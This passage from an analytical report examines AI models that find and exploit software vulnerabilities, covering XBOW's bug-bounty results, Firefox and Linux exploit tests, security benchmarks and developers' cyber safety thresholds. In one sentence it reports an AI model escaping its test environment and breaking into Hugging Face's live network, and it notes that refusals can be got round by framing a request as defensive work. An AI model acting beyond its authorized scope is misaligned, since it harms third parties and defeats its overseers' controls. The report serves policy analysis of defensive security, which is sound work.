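The rows add up to 1,044, slightly less than the total XBOW gave. Organizations had accepted 433 reports (resolved or triaged), about 41% of the submissions and 49% of those they had ruled on. XBOW's claim that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" doesn't fit its own figures. The remaining reports weren't all false, though, because duplicates often describe real flaws that somebody else reported first, and many of the reports marked informative concerned kinds of flaw that a program had excluded.

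For the preceding 90 days, XBOW reported severity ratings of 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These 885 ratings are more than twice the number of reports that organizations had ever accepted. Hundreds of them must therefore be for reports that organizations had not accepted, so the 54 critical ratings are not a count of confirmed critical flaws.

NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities, which matches nothing in XBOW's breakdown and may be an earlier or narrower count. Dolan-Gavitt's slides give 174, but those came from a separate project on software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs. About 650 more findings from that project were waiting because the hardest part to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending them reports. The "1,060 autonomous attacks" in Ziegler's title are the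 same reports submitted to HackerOne, not attempts to break in.

### What the ranking rewarded

HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation points. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher gains 7 points for an accepted report, gains none for an informative one, and usually loses 5 for one judged not applicable. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 more, depending on how it compares with that program's average. An accepted report therefore earns 22 points with a slightly below-average bounty and 57 with an exceptional one. Three reports with slightly below-average bounties earn more points than one with an exceptional bounty, which favors an agent that can test thousands of sites continuously.

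XBOW seems to have won largely this way. CyberScoop reported that it scored around 17, apparently on the 0-to-50 scale that HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines as average reputation per bounty. At that score, most of XBOW's bounties were probably no better than average for the programs that paid them. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. De Moor disagreed, and XBOW did find a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, which affected more than 2,000 machines.

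The process also wasn't fully autonomous. XBOW's staff helped choose the targets and sometimes supplied logins, and engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. Staff also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne required. Ziegler's claim that there was no human in the loop is true of the search and the attack, but not of the whole process. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals in its rankings. At the time, XBOW's bounties didn't cover its computing costs.

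### Live testing in 2026

After reaching first place, XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking and focused on testing customers' software before release. The models its agent uses have since improved. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 without the source code also did better than GPT-5 with it. XBOW concluded that access to the running site mattered more than access to the code.

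XBOW sells live testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Leano (2026), in *How Does Xint Compare to Other AI AppSec Solutions*, argues for analyzing the source first and then testing the running system. He works for Theori, an AI Cyber Challenge finalist, which sells a product that does both.

XBOW has used source code for some of its hardest work. In August 2026 its agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, searched Chrome's code and helped build an attack that took over a Windows computer when the user just opened a web page. The attack combined three previously unknown flaws, which Google has since fixed, and Google paid its top reward of $250,000. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) puts the AI charges at about $40,000. The agents tested ideas, wrote proofs of concept and developed parts of the exploit, while XBOW's researchers chose targets, challenged results and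 decided which parts to combine. The six days in Dolan-Gavitt's title followed months of preparation, including a first full attack that took two months, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

Automated testers are no longer unusual. Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, launched one in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026). HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* dates the start of AI-driven report volume to February 2026. By the summer, HackerOne was checking bounty hunters' identities and using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that human researchers reported about half as many flaws in the code of firms with early access to Mythos Preview.

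### Permission is not part of an ability score

An intruder could do everything to a stranger's site that XBOW's agents do to a customer's. Both look for login pages, try hostile inputs and follow up whatever works. XBOW's work is defensive because the site's owner has agreed to it, the agents stay within the agreed scope, and the owner receives the findings. One program removed XBOW for automatic scanning, which other programs allowed. HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* recommends that programs reconsider such bans. If a program lifted its ban, the same agent could run the same scan there as an authorized service.

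Most of the controls that keep XBOW's agents within scope are outside the model. Software checks each action before it runs, and network rules restrict the agents to the permitted systems. A criminal using the same model would leave those controls out, so a developer can't learn from testing the model alone whether the controls will be in place.

By design, ability tests also don't measure whether an attacker has permission. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. In Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), the best of 19 models had a 69.3% success rate on 300 controlled servers. The leading model in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* solved only 22 of 100 web tasks, each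 of which required the agent to prove four stages of an attack. The scores vary widely with the task, but the testers provided the targets in every case and all the attacks were authorized. A trigger based on such a score would therefore treat a model for penetration testers the same as a model for criminals.

Ziegler notes that XBOW works within a limited test, whereas a full attack continues after the break-in, spreading through the network, securing lasting access and stealing data. A test of those later steps would separate XBOW's usual work from a complete intrusion, though some companies also hire testers to take those steps.

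An agent can also leave its permitted scope without anyone asking it to. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026, an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To know whether a model will stay in scope, a developer has to test that separately from how well it can hack.

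## Can finding a flaw be separated from exploiting it?

XBOW's agents prove that a website has a flaw by attacking it, so finding and exploiting a flaw are almost the same on a live site. They can be much more distinct in source code, where a model may notice the missing length check in the photo viewer, and even produce a photo that crashes it, without being able to take over anyone's computer. If these are separate skills, an AI developer could perhaps measure and restrict the more dangerous one without stopping volunteer maintainers from looking for bugs.

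### The Firefox test

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find vulnerabilities but had very little ability to exploit them. Anthropic worked with Mozilla for two weeks, using the model to search nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code. It found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write an exploit for each. To pass, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine, as an intruder would. The model succeeded twice in several hundred runs from different starting points, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only because the test setup left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer.

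Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them," and that this gave defenders the advantage. The reasoning is that attackers have to exploit the flaws they find, while defenders have to fix them, so a model that is bad at exploiting helps defenders more. Anthropic also estimated that finding a flaw costs roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one.

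That argument assumes attackers can't write exploits themselves. An intelligence agency with its own exploit writers could take a crash found by Opus 4.6 and write the exploit by hand. Defenders therefore had an advantage mostly over attackers without exploit writers, and Anthropic didn't expect even that to last very long.

### Mythos Preview on the same test

A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had repeated the test with Mythos Preview. It produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 more attempts it gained partial control of the processor without completing the attack. Some of the 181 must have exploited the same flaw, because Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports in total. The test also still ran without the sandbox. Even with these qualifications, the increase from 2 working exploits to 181 is very large.

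Discovery seems to have improved more slowly. On the five-step crash scale described earlier, Mythos Preview caused only a little over twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6, though it achieved many more complete takeovers. This is fairly strong evidence that finding and exploiting flaws can improve at different speeds, and that a single score for "cyber ability" can hide a large gain in one of them.

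A developer may not be able to train a model to find flaws without also making it better at exploiting them. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work, and they think the same improvements made it better at writing patches. If they are right, anyone who trains a model to be much better at fixing bugs should expect it to get better at writing exploits too. But this is one company's observation about its own models, and a developer who deliberately tried to separate the skills might succeed.

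Mythos Preview also found flaws that it couldn't exploit. It found several in Linux that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of protection prevented it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also failed to exploit a flaw it found in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate.

An attacker can also exploit a flaw that somebody else found. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. An attacker with such a model can get flaws from public records and patches, so restricting discovery alone would not prevent these N-day attacks.

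### Why defenders write exploits too

Defenders have several uses for exploits, so a developer whose models refuse to write them would harm defenders as well as attackers.

A working exploit helps weed out false reports because it proves that a flaw is real. Memory-safety flaws can usually be confirmed without one. AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it misuses memory, is so reliable at separating real bugs from false ones that all 112 of the Firefox reports described real bugs, although not all of them mattered for security. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. A login page that admits visitors without a password doesn't crash, and the obvious way to prove the flaw is to log in without a password, which is already an exploit.

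Exploits are probably most valuable for deciding what to fix first, because a maintainer with hundreds of open reports needs to know which flaws are more severe than they look. The FreeBSD flaw described earlier looked harmless until Mythos Preview exploited it. A fuzzer had classed a 2024 Linux flaw as one that let a program read memory it shouldn't, but the flaw also let the program change memory, and Mythos Preview used it to take full control of the machine. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its new security model to show that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than earlier reports had suggested.

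A failed exploit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If Mozilla had used Opus 4.6 to rank its software flaws by exploitability, nearly all of them would have been at the bottom of the list. A month later, Anthropic reported 181 exploits from a stronger model. Failure shows only that a particular model didn't succeed with a particular budget, and attackers may have a better model or more patience.

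Defenders also need to check that a patch works. Anthropic recommends rerunning the proof of concept and the program's own tests, as the AI Cyber Challenge systems did. Neither check requires an exploit. *SEC-bench* (2025), a set of tasks built from real flaws, similarly grades patches by whether the error report disappears.

A patch can stop one photo from crashing a program and still leave the flaw in place. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 SEC-bench repair tasks, spending at most $5 on each, but gives two reasons to distrust the result. The model may have remembered the maintainers' published fixes, and a patch that blocks the one supplied input may not block others. Human reviewers in DARPA's contest had rejected many patches for that second reason. A better test is to look for a way around the patch, as an attacker would, which usually requires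 finding more inputs that crash the program but not building a full attack.

By trying to write exploits, defenders also learn which protections are worth having, and they could not learn this from a list of crashes. Carlini and colleagues concluded from their attempts that protections which only make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model will work through the tedious steps quickly. Protections that put up a real barrier are still important.

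### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes a system that handles every step from suspecting a flaw to patching it. The system targeted the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and decides what each program may do. OpenAI concentrated on flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine become "root," the administrator who can do anything. An attacker must already have some access to the machine to use such a flaw, but many people have that access on shared servers.

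Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes how the work passes from one group of AI agents to the next:

1. **Discovery.** Scout agents go through millions of lines of code and pick out the parts most worth checking. Analyst agents then read those parts closely and flag code that looks wrong. At this point the system has only suspicions.
2. **Validation.** Other agents start isolated virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and try to trigger each suspected flaw. They reproduced 1,724.
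3. **Exploitability.** Exploit agents try to get from an ordinary account to root, against the kernel's modern protections. They succeeded with 948 flaws, or 55% of those reproduced.
4. **Patch.** The system drafts a candidate patch, and people review the work before anything goes to the maintainers.

The first two stages are vulnerability discovery in the sense used here, and only the third is exploitation. The fourth doesn't technically depend on the third, since an agent could write and test a patch using only the input that triggers the flaw. But OpenAI counts its candidate patches in terms of the 948 exploitable flaws, so it appears to have used the exploits to decide which flaws to address first. Without the exploitation stage, the system could have sent maintainers up to 1,724 reports with much less indication of which were urgent. The other 776 flaws aren't necessarily harmless, for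 the same reason that the Firefox flaws weren't.

The run cost $1.2 million in model API charges, or about $1,266 for each of the 948 exploitable flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, gives roughly $1,280, and the difference probably comes from rounding the total. The cost per reproduced flaw, exploitable or not, is about $696.

The $1.2 million paid for every stage, including suspected flaws that came to nothing and exploits that failed, so the $1,266 average is not the price of turning one known flaw into an exploit. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its findings. But an attacker would need only one way to become root, not 948, and might find it early in the search.

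Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, but this is an overstatement because a candidate patch is only a proposed fix. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers, with candidate patches, by early November. That is at most 32% of the exploitable flaws. If OpenAI had reported nothing else by then, it held working exploits for at least 644 flaws that maintainers had not heard about. Human review probably explains much of the delay. An Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) says that researchers checked the findings before reporting them, which spares maintainers bad reports but takes time.

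OpenAI also ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, through the same system. Bot Mutiny reports that this model exploited 166 flaws, so the newer one exploited more than five times as many. The increase could reflect greater skill at exploitation, but a model that finds more flaws also has more to exploit. Separating the two effects would require giving both models the same list of flaws.

### How benchmarks divide the skills

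Benchmark designers roughly separate finding a flaw from exploiting it by controlling what an agent knows at the start. If an agent gets the photo viewer's code with no hints and produces a photo that crashes the viewer, it has found the flaw. If it gets that photo at the start, the benchmark tests only whether it can take control.

*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests discovery by giving agents no hint about where the flaw is. Its 344 tasks are based on disclosed flaws: 103 from V8, 104 from SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 from the Linux kernel. Earlier tests often gave a hint, such as the crash report in SEC-bench or the written description in CyberGym. Either could name the faulty function, and finding that function is a large part of a bug hunter's job.

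*ExploitGym* (2026) starts where SEC-bench Pro ends. It gives the agent an input that triggers a flaw, and the agent has to turn it into a working exploit. The benchmark contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and its designers vary the protections on each target to measure their effect. Even with the triggering input, the best-performing model, Mythos Preview, exploited only 157 of the flaws (17%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%).

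*ExploitBench* (2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in V8, but grades attempts in more detail. It awards up to 16 marks, for steps that range from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Its designers criticize other tests for counting a crash as a successful exploit, which leaves out the hardest part of the work. They found a sharp divide between models that were publicly available in May 2026 and models that companies were keeping private.

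Benchmarks can also leave out exploitation entirely. In *CWE-bench* (2026), an agent has to find and repair flaws that the designers planted in real projects, without being given a diagnosis. They note that most security tests for AI agents measure offense. A developer who relies on those tests will learn much less about a model's ability to defend than about its ability to attack.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent starts with | What it has to do |
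|---|---|---|---|
| *SEC-bench Pro* | 344 | Flawed code, with no location | Find and trigger the flaw |
| *ExploitGym* | 898 | An input that triggers a known flaw | Write a working exploit |
| *ExploitBench* | 41 | A known flaw in V8 | Get as far as possible up a 16-step scale |
| *CWE-bench* | 250 | Code with planted flaws | Find and repair them |

Discovery and exploitation tests partly overlap, because a discovery test ends with a crash, which is also one of the first steps on ExploitBench's scale. Memorization is a bigger problem. SEC-bench Pro's flaws are already public, so a model may have read about them in training. Anthropic had the same concern when Opus 4.6 reproduced old Firefox flaws, so it moved on to unknown ones. Exploitation tests also have this weakness, since Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when it attacked known Linux flaws. Testing a model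 on zero-days avoids the problem, but each flaw can no longer be used this way once maintainers have fixed and published it.

A developer can report meaningful separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws like the photo viewer's. Opus 4.6 would have scored well on finding them and very badly on exploiting them. The scores are less informative about flaws in websites, which SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym and ExploitBench don't cover.

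### Offering discovery without exploitation

OpenAI's access rules already roughly separate finding flaws from exploiting them. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, describes two levels of the company's Daybreak program for defenders. Daybreak Blue reduces unnecessary refusals when defenders review code, sort vulnerability reports and check patches. Daybreak Red gives organizations that pass stricter checks access to specialized models for writing exploits and simulating attacks.

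A maintainer with only the first kind of access can still find, confirm and patch the missing length check. But they lose the best evidence about which flaws are most dangerous, and they can't test their protections against a serious attack. That may hardly matter for a small project with five open reports, but it matters much more to Linux kernel maintainers.

The developer still has to decide where discovery stops. ExploitBench's 16 steps offer many places to draw the line between a crash and full control, and none is obviously right. A rule that allowed crashes and refused everything beyond them would be fairly clear for memory-safety flaws. It would fail for the login page, where an attacker can learn how to get in from a good description of the flaw, and for servers, where causing a crash can itself be the attack.

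The wording of a request doesn't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers either. When Carlini and colleagues wanted an exploit for FreeBSD, they told Mythos Preview that exploits would help them sort the bugs and submit the most severe ones. This was true, but a criminal could give the same reason.

An attacker could also use different sources for finding a flaw and exploiting it. OpenAI's system passes each flaw from one group of agents to another, and its design doesn't require the same model at every stage. Someone could find a crash with a model that refuses to write exploits, then have an open-weight model or a human expert turn it into an exploit. Refusals would still make the attack slower and more expensive, particularly against hardened targets, as long as the alternatives are worse at exploitation than the restricted model.

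Even then, the restriction makes the model refuse requests without removing its ability to carry them out. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* reports that OpenAI's specialized GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while its general model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.4% with its refusals reduced. Most of the exploitation skill was therefore already in the general model, and a user who gets past its refusals can use it both to find a flaw and to exploit it.

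## Which safety frameworks and laws treat discovery as a trigger?

AI developers' safety frameworks distinguish less precisely than the benchmarks between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Most of the largest developers mention the discovery of new flaws in their cyber thresholds, but they nearly always pair it with exploitation. A model that could find flaws but never exploit them would probably cross no formal threshold at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. The company might still block requests to look for flaws, because companies sometimes restrict a model without relying on a formal threshold.

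### The Forum's table and later changes

These six companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which published their cyber thresholds side by side on February 13, 2026. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) concludes that nearly every company treats "discovery of zero-day exploits" as a major marker. The Forum considers a model's move from using known weaknesses to finding new ones a notable jump. Every company's text except Google DeepMind's mentions finding new flaws or exploits.

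| Company and level | How discovery appears | Must the target be hardened? | Who has to act or benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Together with exploitation | Only for an alternative route, complete attacks | The model, by automating the work |
| OpenAI, Critical | Together with exploitation | Yes | The model, without human help |
| Anthropic, 2025 text | As an example of help with destructive attacks | No | A person or the model |
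| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned | No | Anyone the model helps |
| Meta, second cyber outcome | Together with exploitation | Yes | The model, by automating the work |
| Microsoft, High | As an example of help with destructive attacks | No | A person with low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, Critical | Together with exploitation | Only for attacks by experts | A low-skilled person or a well-resourced expert |
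| Amazon | Together with exploitation | No | A moderately skilled person |

Anthropic's row is out of date, and the entry was never quite a threshold. The full passage appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had listed "Cyber Operations" among the abilities that needed more investigation, and wrote that it did not yet know what the threshold or the safeguards should be. It added that stricter safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities.

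Eleven days after the Forum's report came out, Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves narrower legal definitions to separate documents. That may be why cyberattacks are missing.

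OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April of that year. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, it repeated the definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it promised a broader framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. But OpenAI was still using the existing threshold on September 1, when it concluded that Astra had crossed it.

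For the other four companies, the Forum's wording matches what METR recorded in December 2025.

### Is finding a flaw enough?

Amazon's threshold combines discovery with exploitation. A model crosses it by helping someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation. A model that only pointed out the photo viewer's missing length check would meet just the first half of the condition. OpenAI's High level also combines the two, since one way to reach it is by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities."

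The condition for Microsoft's High level, as in Anthropic's old text, is substantial help with destructive attacks. The discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" is one example of such help. An exploit chain is a set of exploits that an attacker uses together, so even this example assumes that someone can exploit the flaws.

The Forum's finding is therefore accurate if "zero-day exploits" means working attacks on unknown flaws. But it appears under a heading about zero-day *vulnerability* discovery, which could lead readers to think that most companies treat finding flaws as dangerous in itself, although none of the six thresholds is worded that way.

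Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox but very bad at exploiting them. It would have crossed a threshold that required only discovery, but probably not one that required both abilities.

Companies also have a practical reason not to treat discovery alone as a trigger. Models have been finding zero-days for some time. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, told a US congressional committee that researchers at UC Berkeley had used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find 15 by late spring 2025. If a single new flaw were enough, ordinary commercial models would have met that threshold almost a year before Mythos Preview appeared. Meserole also said that the threat grows as models get better at "both identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities."

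Magic, a startup outside the Forum that builds coding models, did count discovery alone. According to METR, its policy lists several signs of dangerous cyber ability. One is that a model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days *or* of breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth. A model could meet that condition without writing an exploit, and it would also help maintainers find the same flaws for a tenth of the cost.

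Anthropic's filters are another exception. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The second most serious group includes exploit development, break-ins, and "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic tries to block all three. Searches that other models can already do are in a lower-risk group, and fixing a known flaw counts as benign.

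Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, but the company does restrict using its models to find vulnerabilities, even without exploiting them. It reasons that attackers sometimes build exploits from flaws that others have found, and that some flaws are so complex that usually only top experts can find them. It doesn't try to block all discovery because it accepts that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws generally helps defenders more than attackers.

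This rule depends on what other models can do. If a competitor released a model that could find the same flaws as Fable 5, Anthropic would have much less reason to block those searches. The rule also most restricts the searches that would help defenders most, because maintainers can already use other tools to find the remaining flaws.

### Hardened targets

OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's second cyber outcome both require well-protected targets. This should keep a company from treating every break-in to a neglected server as a trigger. It also keeps a lot of ordinary bug finding below both thresholds, because most flaws in open-source software are in projects with few protections.

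Companies don't agree on what counts as hardened. The Frontier Model Forum found little consensus on what "best practice" security means. FreeBSD is a hard case because its compiler protection happened not to cover the flawed function. One assessor could reasonably call it a hardened target that Mythos Preview defeated, while another could say the function was effectively unprotected.

A requirement for hardened targets also excludes systems where attacks may do the most harm. Meserole expects AI discovery and exploitation to have an especially large effect on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often run outdated systems. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of these operators because they weren't worth the effort. A model could make attacking them easy without defeating a hardened target, and so without reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

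### Novices, experts and models acting alone

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks focus on models that enable people with little training to carry out sophisticated attacks, or models that carry out whole attacks without human involvement. Amazon's threshold describes the first situation, and OpenAI's Critical level describes the second.

Most frameworks leave out attackers who are already highly skilled. The Forum suggests this may be because such attackers gain less from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms, but it concedes that they could do the greatest harm.

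This is a gap if the concern is discovery, because a model that only finds flaws would most help attackers who have their own exploit writers. Magic's text covers experts. Microsoft's Critical level does too, but only if the model enables them to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

Thresholds based on automation have a related weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High level vague and objects that a model might greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates anything. That reading may be too strict, because OpenAI defines the High level as removing the bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, "including by" automation, which leaves room for other ways. But the commentary is right that OpenAI doesn't specify how much a model would have to help a human to reach the High level.

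Autonomy doesn't distinguish attackers from defenders either. OpenAI searched the Linux kernel with agents that found flaws and wrote exploits for them largely by themselves. This is close to the company's definition of Critical, but the results went to maintainers.

### Meta's clause about defenders

Meta describes outcomes it wants to prevent, while the other companies mostly describe abilities. Its second cyber outcome is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software "before defenders can find and patch them." The threshold therefore depends on how quickly defenders can find and patch flaws, as well as on the model.

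Suppose a model can find and exploit the photo viewer's flaw within a day. If the maintainers check every change with a similar tool and release fixes within hours, attackers will rarely exploit a flaw before it's fixed, and the outcome doesn't occur. The same model does lead to the outcome if the viewer's only maintainer is a volunteer who reads email on weekends.

If the threshold is taken literally, Meta can't tell whether a model has crossed it just by testing the model. Meta would also need to know how quickly people find and fix flaws across a wide range of popular software. Anthropic's large backlog of unpatched reports is a sign that fixing flaws may be slow, though many of those reports were recent.

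A model could also cross the threshold without changing, for example if maintainers received more reports than they could handle, and fall back below it if they caught up. Meta could affect whether it crosses by choosing who gets the model first. This is odd for a threshold that a company is supposed to set in advance. But unlike the other texts, the clause reflects the fact that a flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed it.

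Meta's detailed scenario for this outcome, which METR quotes, drops the clause about whether defenders can keep up. It covers flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. The model must find and exploit them in a short time, for much less than the black market charges, or both. A company can estimate this far more easily than it can estimate how fast the world's maintainers work. But a month of expert work measures how well hidden a flaw is, which is the same for attackers and defenders.

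Meta's threshold also depends on whether its model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Its model arguably wouldn't meet that condition if another company's model could already do the same thing. Competitors' releases can therefore change the result, as they can under Anthropic's filter rule.

### Why include discovery at all?

Companies seem most worried about exploitation, but they also include discovery in their thresholds. The Forum's report and the companies' own texts suggest three reasons for this.

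Finding new flaws takes expertise that few people have. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to identify the steps that most hold attackers back and to concentrate on keeping models from making those steps easier. Its short list of such bottlenecks includes discovering a new zero-day, planning an attack, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. Meta's reference to a month of expert work reflects the same idea.

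This argument is good but incomplete, because discovery work is scarce for defenders too. A volunteer maintainer is much less likely than a government agency to be able to afford a month of an expert's time, so cheaper discovery might help the maintainer more. Attackers can also avoid the bottleneck by using N-days, which are vulnerabilities somebody else has already discovered.

Developers can also test for discovery before they release a model, for example by planting flaws for it to find. The Forum recommends comparing the model with other available tools, so that a company doesn't treat a model as dangerous for finding flaws that a free fuzzer would have found.

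Such tests have the same problems with memorization and tools as other benchmarks, and the Forum notes that practice networks usually have no defenders. Some tests have also become too easy to be informative. Meserole points out that Mythos Preview completed every task in Cybench, a widely used set of security challenges. Testers can measure exploitation in much the same way, as ExploitGym does, so testability is a reason to base thresholds on abilities generally and doesn't particularly favor discovery.

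The last reason is that discovery is one of the first steps in the "kill chain" of an attack on an unknown flaw. Companies often analyze attacks this way, as a sequence of steps that an attacker has to complete. Once an attacker has the flaw, they can carry out the remaining steps elsewhere, so a developer who waits for exploitation before acting may be too late.

Models seem to get good at finding flaws before they get good at exploiting them, so a trigger based on discovery may give earlier warning than one based on exploitation. Such a trigger could have warned Anthropic with Opus 4.6, though only about a month before the company reported Mythos Preview's far better results on the Firefox test.

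But the earlier a step comes in the chain, the more people have innocent reasons to take it. Almost everyone who maintains software looks for flaws in it, and very few of them break into other people's networks.

### What the companies promise to do

The frameworks are much less specific about responses than about abilities. This table shows the responses each company attached to its cyber threshold and whether the threshold accounts for benefits to defenders.

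| Company | Response | Are benefits to defenders part of the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: no release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Critical: safeguards during development as well | No |
| Anthropic | None, as the current policy has no cyber threshold | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind | Measures to reduce the risk | Possibly, through "expected harm" |
| Meta | Release, no release, or a halt to development, depending on the level | Yes, through how fast defenders find and fix flaws |
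| Microsoft | Safeguards and release decisions that depend on the level | No |
| Amazon | "Appropriate safeguards" | No |

Google DeepMind's threshold is the most general of the six. A model meets it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." Expected harm might not rise at all if defenders used the same model to fix flaws before anyone could exploit them. The threshold can be read as taking this defensive use into account, but its wording doesn't require that.

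Meta's responses are the bluntest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the advocacy group's assessment of AI companies, summarizes them in three levels. Meta will release a model that gives attackers no significant help. It will not release one that helps them significantly but couldn't make a catastrophe possible by itself. If a model could make a catastrophe possible by itself and Meta finds no way to reduce the risk, Meta will stop developing it.

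By December 2025, all six companies had promised to hold back a model if they couldn't make it safe enough to release, according to METR. All except Amazon had also set conditions for halting development. None of the thresholds requires a model to refuse to look for flaws. OpenAI, for example, has to reduce the risk "sufficiently," which it could try to do with refusals, identity checks, monitoring or a mix of these. A maintainer therefore can't tell from the threshold whether they will still be able to use the next model to search their own code.

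The Forum believes that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, and it notes that some frameworks mention these benefits. Anthropic has made the most general commitment, which is to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. But these reports only have to cover the dangers listed in its policy, which no longer include cyberattacks.

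Anthropic's actions have been stricter than its policy. In *Claude Mythos #2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of a step-change in the model's cyber abilities, in both discovery and exploitation. By then, the policy had lacked a cyber entry for more than a month. A company can evidently treat discovery as a hazard without having promised to, but outsiders can predict such a decision less easily than one based on a published threshold.

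### Laws in Europe, California and New York

Of the three most relevant sets of rules, only Europe's mentions vulnerability discovery. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk, including "cyber offence," which means help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks. The Code lists "automated vulnerability discovery" and exploit generation as examples of how a model could make attacks more harmful.

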